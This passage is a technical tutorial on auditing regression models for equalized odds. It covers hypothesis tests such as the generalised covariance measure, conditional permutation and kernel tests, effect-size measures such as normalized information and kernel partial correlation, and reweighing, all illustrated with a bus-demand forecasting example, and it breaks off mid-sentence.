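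The proof hides group membership in the outcome. It starts with a forecast that violates equalized odds and a test that usually detects the violation. It then alters the ninth decimal place of each demand figure, making the digit even for the low-demand group and odd for the high-demand group. The altered figure determines the group, so the forecast can reveal nothing more about it, and equalized odds holds for the altered data. But the figures have changed by only about a billionth of a trip, so the test still rejects almost as often as before, and its rejections are now false alarms.

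Shah and Peters show that any given test misses at least one of the endlessly many ways to hide the group. A test could inspect the ninth decimal place, for example, but it would still miss a group hidden in some other way. Larger samples do not help, and neither does an upper limit on the size of the outcome. The theorem requires a continuous outcome, but the group label may be discrete.

Demographic parity is easier to test than equalized odds, because an auditor can shuffle the group labels across all cases and the resulting test is valid for any distribution.

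The theorem matters even though real demand figures are unlikely to encode group membership in their ninth decimal place. It shows that a test can have power only if its user rules out some of the distributions under which equalized odds holds, and doing that safely requires some knowledge of the data. Each test below therefore depends on an assumption about how well one can estimate some relationship with the outcome.

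### Multiplying two sets of residuals

The test that Shah and Peters propose, the generalised covariance measure, needs two ordinary regressions. The auditor predicts the forecast Ŷ from Y, predicts A from Y, and multiplies the two residuals for each case to get R. The test statistic is

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where n is the number of cases. Under the null hypothesis T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the auditor rejects at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

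This requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. That holds if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which many standard methods achieve when the true relationship is reasonably smooth. Because the condition is on the product, an excellent estimate of one relationship can make up for a mediocre estimate of the other.

If both regressions were exact, 100 cases would be enough to catch the calibrated forecast, since T would average about 3.9.

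This method differs from the usual test of partial correlation in its denominator. Suppose that forecasts and the sensitive attribute, say the share of residents over 65, both vary more in busy districts. The two can be independent at every level of demand and still have large residuals in the same districts. In a simple case of this kind from Shah and Peters, the standard deviation of R is √3 times what the usual test assumes, which raises the test's false alarm rate from 5% to about 26% in large samples. Dividing by the actual standard deviation of R corrects this. Testing whether the residuals are fully independent would make the problem worse, because in this case they are dependent even though the null hypothesis is true.

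The generalised covariance measure detects only violations that produce a nonzero average covariance between forecast and group. The noisy repaired forecast therefore passes. A forecast might also pass if its gaps between groups at different levels of demand cancel out.

An auditor can reduce this blind spot by running the test on several transformations of the forecast, such as its square or an indicator for forecasts below 60 trips, and taking the largest statistic. The square would expose the noisy forecast, since extra variance raises the average square. The auditor has to choose the transformations before looking at the data and adjust the critical value for the number of transformations.

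### Resampling the sensitive attribute

Romano and colleagues designed what they describe as the first test specifically for equalized odds. It compares the real sensitive attribute with artificial copies that satisfy the criterion by construction. The auditor needs a finished model and test cases not used to train it, and proceeds as follows.

1. Estimate the distribution of A given Y. With two groups, Bayes' rule turns the distribution of outcomes in each group into the probability of each group at a given outcome. With a continuous attribute such as age, quantile regression can do the same job.
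2. Split the test cases in two. On the first half, fit a model r(A, Y) that predicts the forecast Ŷ from the attribute and the outcome.
3. On the second half, compute the average squared error of r using the real attribute. Call it t*.
4. For each case in the second half, draw a resampled attribute Ã from the estimated distribution of A given Y, without looking at the forecast. Compute the average squared error again with Ã in place of A. Repeat this K times to get t₁, …, t_K.
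5. Compute the p-value

p = (1 + number of copies k with t_k ≤ t*) / (K + 1).

For the districts, the first step gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(y − 80)/10)) that a district with y trips belongs to the high-demand group. This probability is 12% at 60 trips, 50% at 80 and 88% at 100. A district with 60 trips therefore gets the high-demand label in about 12% of the copies, regardless of its real group or forecast.

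If equalized odds holds, the real attribute is statistically indistinguishable from the copies once the outcome is known, so its error is equally likely to have any rank and the p-value is valid. If equalized odds fails in a way that r can capture, the real attribute predicts the forecast better than the copies do, so t* is smaller than most of the copies' errors and the p-value is small. For the calibrated forecast, a perfectly fitted r has a squared error of 96 with the real groups and about 154 with resampled ones.

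The first version that Romano and colleagues posted had the inequality reversed, which would give large p-values to the worst violations. The published version is correct. The 1 in the numerator counts the real data as one of the possible draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), or 0.001 with 999 copies.

In one simulation, Romano and colleagues drew 90% of cases from one group and gave the groups mirror-image relationships between two features and the outcome. An ordinary linear model learned mainly the majority's relationship. Its typical error was 1.79 in the majority and 5.48 in the minority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. Retraining the model with a fairness penalty raised the p-value to 0.476.

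The p-value is valid for any measure of fit, but the choice of measure determines which violations the test can find. Romano and colleagues warn that their test can miss some. With squared error, the test compares only the average forecasts at each outcome. For the noisy repaired forecast, the best prediction of Ŷ is 0.75Y + 20 in both groups, so knowing the real group does not help and the test has essentially no power. An auditor can instead let r model the whole distribution and score it by the probability it assigns to the observed forecasts. The fitted model would then capture the difference in variance, which is 400 in the low-demand group and 150 in the other, and the real labels would fit better than the copies.

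### When the resampling is wrong

The test assumes that the copies come from the true distribution of A given Y. This avoids the impossibility theorem, because conditional independence is testable when that distribution is known. In practice the auditor has to estimate it. One reviewer of *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020) complained in a published review that the paper gave very little attention to how to do this. The estimate does not use the forecast, so the auditor can improve it with other data that contain both the attribute and the outcome, such as records from earlier years.

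If the auditor ignored the outcome and drew the copies from the overall mix of groups, the copies would represent demographic parity instead of equalized odds. A smaller error produces copies between the two criteria, and the test may then reject a forecast that meets equalized odds.

False alarms are most likely when the copies contain combinations that rarely occur in the real data, such as a district in the low-demand group with 140 trips. The model r was fitted to few such cases and may predict badly for them, and a flexible neural network is particularly likely to be erratic there. The real attribute rarely produces these combinations, so it looks better than the copies for reasons unrelated to fairness. Auditors can check for this by comparing the group shares at each level of demand in the copies and the real data.

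The test also assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely true of demand data. Suppose an operator has a year of daily forecasts for each of 20 districts, which gives 7,300 cases but only 20 group labels. If a few districts in one group have persistently high forecasts for reasons unrelated to the group, the pattern repeats every day and can look like overwhelming evidence against equalized odds. If the auditor redraws the label separately for each day, the copies vary far less than the real labels could have by chance. The auditor should instead draw one label per district for the whole year, based on the district's full demand record, although a test with only 20 districts will be weak.

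### Shuffling instead of drawing new values

Resampling can give the copies a different mix of groups from the real data. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, avoid this by rearranging the real values of the attribute. A uniform shuffle would break the relationship between A and Y, so their method favors shuffles that preserve it. The probability of a shuffle π, which gives case i the attribute of case π(i), is proportional to

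q(A_π(1) | Y₁) × q(A_π(2) | Y₂) × … × q(A_π(n) | Y_n),

where q is the estimated distribution of A given Y.

There are too many possible shuffles to list, so the method builds one through repeated swaps. It pairs the cases at random and exchanges the attributes within each pair with odds equal to the likelihood of the exchanged arrangement divided by that of the current one. It then repeats this many times with new pairs. Suppose a low-demand district has 78 trips and a high-demand district has 82. Each could easily have belonged to the other group, so they exchange attributes with probability 40%. If they had 60 and 100 trips instead, the probability would be under 2%.

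The method still needs a good estimate of A given Y. Berrett and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate bounds how far the false alarm rate can rise, and that for the worst possible test statistic the rise is no larger than with resampling. This is a reason to prefer shuffling, although it does not show that shuffling is better for every statistic. Berrett and colleagues also tried the test on data from Capital Bikeshare, Washington's bicycle-sharing system.

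### Several attributes at once

A forecast can pass separate tests for sex and age and still be distributed differently for older women than for everyone else with the same outcome. To detect this, the auditor has to test sex and age jointly, as a single sensitive attribute A with several components. The distribution of A given Y then becomes hard to estimate, especially when some components are categories and others are numbers. Even when all of them are categories, each added attribute divides the data into smaller cells.

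Lai and Guan (2025), in *FairICP*, get around this by reversing the direction of the estimate. By Bayes' rule,

q(A_π(i) | Y_i) = q(Y_i | A_π(i)) × q(A_π(i)) / q(Y_i).

When one multiplies this over all the cases, the factors q(A_π(i)) include every real attribute value exactly once, whatever the shuffle, and so do the factors q(Y_i). Both products are therefore the same for all shuffles and cancel. What remains is a probability proportional to

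q(Y₁ | A_π(1)) × q(Y₂ | A_π(2)) × … × q(Y_n | A_π(n)).

The auditor now has to model only the outcome given the attributes. The outcome is usually a single number, so this is an ordinary prediction problem however many attributes there are. An operator could use standard regression tools to estimate how demand depends on residents' age, income and race, without estimating the joint distribution of those three attributes at each level of demand. Lai and Guan call the method inverse conditional permutation.

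The two kinds of permutation are identical when they use the true distributions. With estimated distributions, the inverse method has the better error bound if the estimate of Y given A is more accurate on average than the estimate of A given Y. Lai and Guan simulated data with up to 25 attributes and used 200 cases to fit the distributions. The inverse method came closer to the correct swap probabilities with both estimation techniques they tried. The simulated outcome was a linear function of at most five attributes plus normal noise. This suits a model of Y given A, as they acknowledge for one of the techniques. If the outcome depended on the attributes in a complicated way, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

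The permuted copies can replace the resampled ones in the steps above, but how one computes the p-value depends on the statistic. A small prediction error is evidence of a violation, so one counts the copies whose error is no larger than the real one. With a measure of dependence such as kernel partial correlation, large values are evidence of a violation, so one counts the copies whose value is at least as large as the real one. Lai and Guan's printed algorithm uses the inequality for a prediction error, so anyone who applies it with kernel partial correlation should reverse the inequality.

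### Kernel tests

Kernel tests check for many kinds of dependence at once, so they are useful when the auditor doesn't know whether a violation affects averages, spread or something else. A kernel is a formula for how similar two values are, and a suitable kernel implicitly represents each value by a very large collection of transformed versions of it. The best-known example, the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), takes these versions of Ŷ and A, removes whatever Y can predict, and measures whether the remainders are related. In principle, it can detect differences in spread or shape that the generalised covariance measure misses, such as those in the noisy repaired forecast.

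To get a p-value, the analyst compares the statistic with a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which software approximates by a gamma distribution or by simulation. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the practical drawbacks. Running time grows with the cube of the sample size, so ten times as many cases take about a thousand times as long. Two faster versions, RCIT and RCoT, replace the full kernel with a limited number of random features. All three tests are sensitive to settings such as the kernel's bandwidth, which determines how close two values must be to count as similar, and none of them easily handles a mixture of categories and numbers.

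KCI also guarantees only that, for any one distribution satisfying conditional independence, the false alarm rate approaches the stated level as the sample grows. The sample size needed depends on the distribution, and by the impossibility theorem no sample size is enough for all such distributions if the test is to have any power. An older kernel test groups similar outcomes into clusters and shuffles within each cluster, so it has the same problem as sorting demand into bands.

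*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces false alarms in KCI to errors in predicting the transformed variables from the outcome. If those predictions leave part of the outcome's influence in both remainders, the remainders are related even when equalized odds holds. According to the paper, the theorem's hidden decimal places do not explain why these tests fail so often on ordinary data.

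They also show that the kernel applied to the outcome matters more than earlier work had recognized. This kernel lets the test detect gaps at different levels of demand separately, so a gap favoring one group in quiet districts no longer cancels a gap favoring the other in busy ones. A well-chosen kernel is necessary for good power, but it also tends to raise the false alarm rate. The generalised covariance measure, which is nearly a special case of KCI, avoids some of these false alarms because it gives up this local sensitivity. An auditor with a few hundred cases may reasonably prefer this measure, applied to a few transformations of the forecast chosen in advance.

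In *Kernel-Based Equalized Odds*, Ni and Huo (2025) define a kernel statistic for equalized odds itself. Computing it takes time proportional to the square of the sample size, or less with an approximation. They prove a bound on how far the estimate is likely to fall from the true value, and suggest using the bound as a certificate of compliance. Their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments for later. For a continuous outcome, the impossibility theorem means such a bound can give a useful test only with further assumptions about the data.

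### What a large p-value does not show

A large p-value means the test did not detect a violation. The forecast may meet the criterion, the sample may be too small, or the test may be unable to detect the kind of violation present.

In the districts example, suppose the operator uses the repaired forecast but adds a fixed number of trips to every forecast for the high-demand group. The table shows how sample size affects the rate at which the generalised covariance measure would reject equalized odds at the 5% level if both of its regressions were exact.

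| Test cases | Gap of 0.5 trips | Gap of 2 trips | Gap of 5 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6% | 19% | 76% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With 400 cases, the operator would miss a 2-trip gap about 80% of the time. With 100,000 cases, it would almost always reject a forecast because of a half-trip gap, which is too small to change how many buses anyone needs.

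The smaller sample sizes are realistic. Romano and colleagues tested models on 20% of each data set, about 3,100 people in a survey of medical spending and about 400 American communities in data on violent crime. Over 20 random splits, models trained for equalized odds had p-values scattered between 0 and 1 on both data sets. This is expected when the criterion holds, but a test with little power gives much the same result. The p-values are therefore weaker evidence of fairness for the crime models, which were tested on the smaller sample.

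Lai and Guan found a similar contrast with kernel partial correlation, which is 0 when equalized odds holds and at most 1. On a data set of 100,000 people's incomes, a model with a value of 0.025 failed the test in 80% of random splits. On the 1,994 communities in the crime data, a model with a value of 0.054 failed in 37%. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the values are not strictly comparable, but ranking the models by rejection rate would have made the one with the larger measured violation look fairer.

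For the same reason, a p-value is a poor score for comparing models. Romano and colleagues ran another simulation in which 90% of cases came from one group. They used 2,000 cases to fit r and 2,000 for the test. The table gives the typical size of each model's errors.

| Model | Error, majority | Error, minority | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the group as an input | 1.020 | 1.659 | 0.001 |
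| Ordinary, with the group as an input | 1.007 | 1.175 | 0.001 |
| Fairness penalty, without the group | 1.303 | 1.240 | 0.629 |
| Fairness penalty, with the group | 1.061 | 1.053 | 0.402 |

The two ordinary models have the same p-value, although giving one of them the group as an input removed most of the difference in error. When the criterion holds, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so the third model's 0.629 doesn't show that it is fairer than the fourth. The difference between their p-values could easily be chance. A reviewer of *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* asked for the size of the violations alongside the p-values, which would have settled such comparisons.

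Power also depends on how much the groups overlap in demand. In the districts example, about 22% of the labels change each time the auditor draws a copy. If the groups averaged 40 and 120 trips instead of 60 and 100, only about 3% would change, because demand alone would nearly always identify the group. The copies would then be almost the same as the real data, so the test could miss even a large gap in forecasts. At any level of demand where only one group occurs, there are no forecasts to compare between groups, so no test can find a violation.

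A p-value is also less informative if the developer used the test to choose the model. Romano and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the whole data set, partly by whether the resulting model passed their test, and then reported results on new random splits of the same data. They acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic. A developer who tries many models and keeps one that passes will sometimes keep one that passed by luck, so an auditor should rerun the test on cases the developer has never used.

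## Measuring the size of a violation

P-values depend on the sample size, so an operator who wants to know whether this year's forecast is fairer than last year's needs a measure of the violation's size that converges to a single value as the sample grows. Huang, Deb and Sen (2020) note in *Kernel Partial Correlation Coefficient* that the methods developed over the previous 60 years for detecting conditional dependence were mostly designed to test for it rather than measure its strength.

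The simplest measure of a violation's size is the gap between the groups' average forecasts at the same true demand, which bus planners can easily understand. But it misses violations where the groups' forecasts differ only in spread, as with the noisy repaired forecast. Measuring those requires comparing the groups' whole distributions of forecasts.

### Turning densities into probabilities of a group

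With two groups, equalized odds holds when the ratio

r(y, ŷ) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = 1, Y = y) / P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = 0, Y = y)

is 1 for every outcome y and prediction ŷ. For continuous predictions P stands for a density. Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing is unreliable, because a small error in the denominator can change the ratio greatly. Steinberg and colleagues avoid this with Bayes' rule, which says that for each group a

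P(ŷ | a, y) = P(a | y, ŷ) × P(ŷ | y) / P(a | y).

The factor P(ŷ | y) is the same for both groups and cancels, which leaves

r(y, ŷ) = [P(A = 1 | y, ŷ) / P(A = 0 | y, ŷ)] ÷ [P(A = 1 | y) / P(A = 0 | y)].

Only probabilities of group membership remain, and an ordinary classifier can estimate them. The auditor trains one classifier to predict the group from the outcome, and another to predict it from the outcome and the audited model's prediction. Both are separate from the audited model, which can be a black box or even a person making decisions.

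The ratio shows how much the forecast changes the odds on a district's group. Among districts with 80 trips the two groups are equally common, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the calibrated forecast for such a district is 88, the odds that it belongs to the high-demand group rise to about 3.8 to 1, and r is 3.8. To get a single figure, Steinberg and colleagues average over all n cases:

r̂ = (1/n) Σ [ρ(1 | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / (1 − ρ(1 | yᵢ, ŷᵢ))] × [(1 − ρ(1 | yᵢ)) / ρ(1 | yᵢ)],

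where ρ(1 | …) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that A = 1. With perfect classifiers and unlimited data, the calibrated forecast would score 7.7.

A few unusual districts account for much of that score. Among the high-demand group's districts with 80 trips, about one in 80 has a forecast above 110, and these few contribute about 27% of the average ratio for all the group's districts with 80 trips. A sample that happened to contain none of them, or several, would give a quite different score.

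The score can also depend on which group the auditor labels 1. For the noisy repaired forecast, the score is 1.14 if group 1 is the high-demand group. It is infinite if group 1 is the low-demand group, because that group's forecasts are so spread out that the ratio grows faster than the extreme cases become rare. With more than two groups, each pair has its own ratio, so five groups need ten ratios.

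### Normalized information

The same classifiers give a better-behaved measure. Conditional mutual information, which is what the prediction reveals about the group beyond what the outcome reveals, is the average of log[P(a | y, ŷ) / P(a | y)]. Steinberg and colleagues estimate it as

Î = (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)],

where aᵢ is the actual group of case i. They then divide by

Ĥ = −(1/n) Σ log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ),

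which estimates the uncertainty about the group that remains once the outcome is known. The result is 0 when equalized odds holds and 1 when outcome and prediction together determine the group. It works for any number of groups, and the logarithm limits the influence of rare cases.

In the districts example, knowing the demand leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the group. The calibrated forecast removes 0.17 bits of that uncertainty, so the normalized measure is 0.34. For the noisy repaired forecast, the measure is about 0.07.

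Xu proves that the conditional mutual information, I, limits how large disparities can be. Let h be any function of the prediction and g any function of the sensitive attribute, both with values between −1 and 1. The absolute covariance of h and g at each outcome, averaged over all outcomes, is at most √(2I), with I in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For the lender's model, I is 0.028 nats, so the limit is 0.24. With approval and group each coded as −1 and 1, the average absolute covariance is 0.16.

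The limit covers every cutoff and every other use of the prediction, which helps an auditor who doesn't know how the prediction will be used. It is less informative about any particular outcome, because a severe violation confined to a rare level of demand would barely raise the average.

### The measures on simulated data

Steinberg and colleagues tried both measures on four simulations, including the one with unequal spread mentioned earlier. Each simulation had 1,000 cases, about 70% of them in one group, and normally distributed errors. In one simulation the groups did not differ, and in each of the others they differed in only one way.

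| Difference between the groups | Averaged ratio | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | About 0 |
| Average prediction | 9.71 | 0.89 |
| Average outcome | 6.36 | 0.84 |
| Spread of the predictions | 1.73 | 0.32 |

When they shifted one group's outcomes but not its predictions, demographic parity held because the predictions had the same overall distribution in both groups. But cases with the same outcome received different predictions, and both measures detected this. Both also responded to the difference in spread. For the fair score, the information estimate was slightly negative, at −0.006. The estimate can fall below zero, even though the true value can't, if the classifier that uses the prediction does slightly worse on new cases than the one that doesn't.

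The two measures gave different results on the data about violent crime in American communities. Steinberg and colleagues trained a series of models with an increasingly heavy penalty on differences in average predictions, and equalized odds appeared to hold at a lighter penalty when measured by the ratio than by the information measure. They attributed this to averaging, since a model that is equally unfair to both groups could look fair on average. This cannot happen with exact probabilities. If both groups have the same range of predictions at an outcome, r averages exactly 1 over the cases from group 0 and more than 1 over those from group 1 unless the distributions match, so the two groups' deviations cannot cancel. Errors in the classifiers are a more likely explanation, because they can push the estimated ratio below 1.

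### When the classifier is too weak

*FR-Train* (2020), which presents a training method based on mutual information, proves that

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = max E[log D(A | Y, Ŷ)] + H(A | Y),

where D ranges over all possible classifiers and H(A | Y) is the uncertainty that Ĥ estimates. Any classifier short of the best therefore gives too low a figure, and a careless audit flatters the model. The noisy repaired forecast shows how far this can go. An ordinary logistic regression can only raise or lower the odds steadily as the forecast rises, so it would find no use for this forecast and would report no violation, however much data the operator had. Steinberg and colleagues caught the difference in spread because they gave their logistic regression curved functions of the inputs.

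The classifier that sees only the outcome causes the opposite error. If it models the link between demand and group badly, the forecast can seem informative about group only because it stands in for demand, which makes a fair forecast look unfair. A classifier's shortfall is how far its average log probability falls below that of a perfect classifier. On new cases, the expected estimate is the true information, minus the shortfall of the classifier that sees the prediction, plus the shortfall of the one that doesn't. This suggests trying several classifiers for each of the two jobs and keeping the one with the highest average log probability on cases it was not trained on.

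Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) that the choice of classifier makes a large difference on real data. They applied 22 prediction models to each of three data sets, measured the models' fairness with different classifiers, and compared the rankings. For equalized odds, the table gives the rank correlation between each classifier's rankings and those from ordinary logistic regression. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

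| Classifier | Law students' grades | Crime rates | Insurance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The agreement in the first two rows is not very reassuring, because ridge and lasso are logistic regression with a mild penalty on the coefficients, and they also miss differences in spread. An auditor cannot simply trust the more flexible classifiers either, since the two kernel versions had a rank correlation of −0.59 with each other on the insurance data. In simulations, the disagreement grew as the groups moved further apart and the classifiers became nearly certain. Near-certainty is a particular problem for a ratio of odds, because probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost the same but their odds differ about tenfold.

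An auditor could do without classifiers by sorting demand and forecasts into bands and counting. Counts tend to err upwards. In large samples, according to Xu, the average excess is about

K_Y (K_Ŷ − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2n) nats,

where each K is the number of bands or groups. With ten bands of demand, ten of forecasts, two groups and 400 districts, the formula gives 0.11 nats for a forecast that is perfectly fair. The calibrated forecast's true value is only 0.12. The formula is strained with so few districts per cell, but the warning stands.

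### Continuous sensitive attributes

An attribute such as the share of residents over 65 has no classes for a classifier to predict. *FairReweighing*, by Xiaoyin Xi and Zhe Yu, keeps the formula for Î but replaces the classifiers with two linear regressions that predict A, and treats their errors as normally distributed. The regression that uses Y and Ŷ has residual standard deviation σ₁. The other, which should use Y alone, has residual standard deviation σ₂.

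The measure then reduces to something simple. Apart from a constant, the log density of case i is

−log σ − (residual of case i)² / (2σ²).

Since σ² is the average squared residual, the last term averages −½ in both regressions and cancels. What remains is

Ĉ = log(σ₂ / σ₁).

The published definition contains a slip. The general formula uses the density of A given Y, but the regression equation predicts A from Ŷ instead. Taken literally, that equation would measure the violation of sufficiency, which is how much the outcome adds to what the prediction reveals about A. For the districts, this would reverse the ranking of the two forecasts. The calibrated forecast would score 0 and the repaired one 0.11, whereas the version with Y gives 0.14 and 0.

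The reported results suggest that the printed equation has a misprint. In one experiment, Xi and Yu simulated people's jump heights and fitted an ordinary linear regression with sex among its inputs. The errors of such a regression are uncorrelated with sex and with its predictions, so the printed equation would give about 0 for sex, but they report 0.089. If jump height is proportional to body height plus power, the version with Y would give 0.084, based on the averages and spreads they list. Anyone who reuses the measure should still check which regression their software fits.

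Even in the correct version, Ĉ is narrower than conditional mutual information. It equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the partial correlation between A and Ŷ given Y, so it is zero exactly when Darlington's 1971 criterion holds. For jointly normal data, Ĉ equals the conditional mutual information. For other data it captures only linear dependence, and the noisy repaired forecast scores 0. Ĉ is never negative on the cases used to fit the regression, because adding Ŷ to a least-squares regression never increases the sum of squared residuals on those cases. Its sign therefore can't show which group the model favors, although Xi and Yu write that it does. All the values they report are positive.

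### Maximal correlation

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed measuring violations by maximal correlation, which is not limited to straight lines. For two variables U and V it is

HGR(U, V) = max ρ(f(U), g(V)),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation and the maximum runs over all transformations f and g with finite, nonzero variance. (The initials stand for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi.) Among cases with the same outcome, it is 0 only if Ŷ and A are independent, and 1 if either determines the other. For two jointly normal variables it is simply the size of their ordinary correlation, as *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) notes.

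Among districts with 80 trips, the group and the calibrated forecast have an ordinary correlation of 0.63 and a maximal correlation of 0.65, so transforming the variables barely increases the correlation. For the noisy repaired forecast, the ordinary correlation is 0 and the maximal correlation is about 0.30.

A small share of districts can be enough to make the maximal correlation 1. Suppose older residents are a majority in one district in a hundred, and the model forecasts exactly zero trips for those districts and no others. Then f and g can both single out those districts, so the maximal correlation is 1 even if the forecast is unrelated to age everywhere else.

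Allowing any f and g also leads to overfitting in finite samples. If every district has a different share of older residents, f can map each share to that district's forecast, which makes the correlation perfect even when the data are pure noise. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, point out that practical versions avoid this only by restricting the transformations. Mary and colleagues smooth the data onto a grid with kernel density estimates, and other researchers use neural networks. The reported value then depends on grid sizes or network settings that are hard to interpret.

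Giuliani and colleagues also object that maximal correlation responds to differences in spread, which may be ethically harmless. This sensitivity is an advantage for someone who has chosen equalized odds, because the criterion forbids such differences.

### Kernel partial correlation

In principle maximal correlation can cover several attributes at once, and *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) shows that its main properties carry over. But the density estimates become difficult as attributes are added. For this reason Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, chose the coefficient that Huang and colleagues had introduced. Applied to equalized odds, it is

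ρ²(Ŷ, A | Y) = E[MMD²(P(Ŷ | A, Y), P(Ŷ | Y))] / E[MMD²(δ_Ŷ, P(Ŷ | Y))].

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that depends on a chosen kernel. The numerator measures how far the distribution of forecasts at a given demand moves when one learns A. The denominator measures how far it moves when one learns the forecast itself, where δ_Ŷ is the distribution concentrated on that single value. With a suitable kernel, the coefficient is 0 exactly when equalized odds holds and 1 exactly when A and Y together determine the forecast. It is undefined for a perfect forecast, because demand alone then determines the forecast and the denominator is zero.

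A value of 1 means something different for the kernel coefficient than for normalized information. If every forecast in one group were higher than every forecast in the other, the forecast would reveal the group, so normalized information would be 1. The kernel coefficient would still be below 1 if the forecasts varied at random within each group.

The estimate needs no classifier and no density. For each district, the auditor finds the one with the closest demand, and separately the one that is closest in demand and sensitive attributes together. If forecasts resemble those of the second neighbor more than those of the first, the attributes matter. In symbols, with k for the kernel,

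ρ̂² = [avg k(ŷᵢ, ŷ of second neighbor) − avg k(ŷᵢ, ŷ of first neighbor)] / [avg k(ŷᵢ, ŷᵢ) − avg k(ŷᵢ, ŷ of first neighbor)].

This is fast even for large samples and works for several attributes of mixed types. But the auditor has to decide how many trips' difference in demand should count as much as, say, a ten-year difference in age.

The coefficient also depends on the kernel. The simplest kernel multiplies the two forecasts, which makes the coefficient the share of the forecasts' variance that the group explains at a given demand. This share is 0.23 for the calibrated forecast but 0 for the noisy one. A Gaussian kernel can detect the violation in both, but the calibrated forecast's coefficient is then 0.05, 0.10 or 0.17 for kernel widths of 5, 10 or 20 trips, respectively. Values from audits that used different kernels are therefore not comparable.

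### Choosing between the measures

The table gives the exact value of each measure for the district forecasts, the value an auditor would get with unlimited data and perfect estimates. The repaired forecast meets equalized odds, so it scores 1 on the ratio and 0 on every other measure.

| Measure | Calibrated forecast | Noisy repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged ratio, high-demand over low-demand group | 7.7 | 1.14 |
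| Averaged ratio, low-demand over high-demand group | 7.7 | Infinite |
| Normalized information | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Information from linear regressions (nats) | 0.14 | 0 |
| Maximal correlation at 80 trips | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Kernel partial correlation, Gaussian kernel 20 trips wide | 0.17 | 0.01 |

In practice the choice depends largely on the sensitive attribute and on what the auditor can estimate well.

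| Measure | Sensitive attribute | What the auditor must estimate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged ratio | Two groups | Two classifiers | Patterns the classifiers cannot represent |
| Normalized information | Any number of groups | Two classifiers | Patterns the classifiers cannot represent |
| Information from linear regressions | One number, or two groups coded 0 and 1 | Two linear regressions | Differences in spread, and gaps that cancel out |
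| Maximal correlation | Groups or numbers, but hard for several at once | Densities, or the best transformations | Patterns that the limits on f and g exclude |
| Kernel partial correlation | Any, including several of mixed types | Nearest neighbors, with a chosen kernel and scales | Differences to which the kernel is insensitive |

When the attribute has only a few groups, normalized information is the easiest measure to defend, because the auditor can judge the classifiers by their performance on new cases. For continuous or multiple attributes, kernel partial correlation has the fewest requirements. With either measure, it helps to recompute it on resampled copies of the attribute to see what score a fair forecast would get from a sample of that size.

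None of these measures is in trips, so they can give a negligible difference the worst possible score. Suppose a forecast equals actual demand, plus one hundredth of a trip in every high-demand district. Demand and forecast together then determine the group with certainty. Normalized information, maximal correlation and kernel partial correlation are all 1, and the averaged ratio is infinite, even though the difference is too small to change where any bus is sent. Giuliani and colleagues criticize maximal correlation for ignoring scale in this way. Their simplest indicator, the slope of the prediction on the sensitive attribute, has units but doesn't account for the outcome. Its nearest counterpart for equalized odds is the gap between the groups' average forecasts at the same demand. An auditor should report that gap at several levels of demand, alongside whichever measure covers the rest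 of the distribution.

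## Training regression models towards equalized odds

A developer who finds that a model violates equalized odds can change the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the finished model's predictions (post-processing). *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 341 methods for all kinds of fairness, of which more than 200 work during training and only 56 afterwards. Few methods aim at equalized odds for real-valued predictions.

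### Weighting the training data

When group and outcome are related, a model that minimizes its error learns to rely on the group, or on features that stand in for it. Reweighing removes the relationship before training by giving each case the weight

W(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y),

where P(a, y) is how often the group and the outcome occur together. Cases count for more if their combination is rarer than it would be with group and outcome unrelated. Of the lender's 2,000 past applicants, 65% repaid, but only 50% of group 1 did. Each repayer in group 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.65/0.5 = 1.3, and each defaulter 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. With the corresponding weights in group 0, both groups have a repayment rate of 65%.

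Faisal Kamiran and colleagues introduced these weights for yes-or-no outcomes. *FairReweighing* extends them to real numbers by estimating the three probabilities as densities. One version counts the training cases within a fixed distance of each case. The other places a small bell curve on every case and adds up the curves. Both can handle several attributes at once, and the weighted data can train any model that accepts weights.

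In the districts example, a linear regression on the weighted data produces exactly the repaired forecast, 1.25S + 0.75m + 20. At a true demand of y, the combination S + 0.6m equals 0.6y plus an error with variance 96 that is unrelated to the group. After weighting, demand is unrelated to the group too, so the group adds nothing once the model has this combination. Demand has a variance of 800, so the regression gives the combination a weight of

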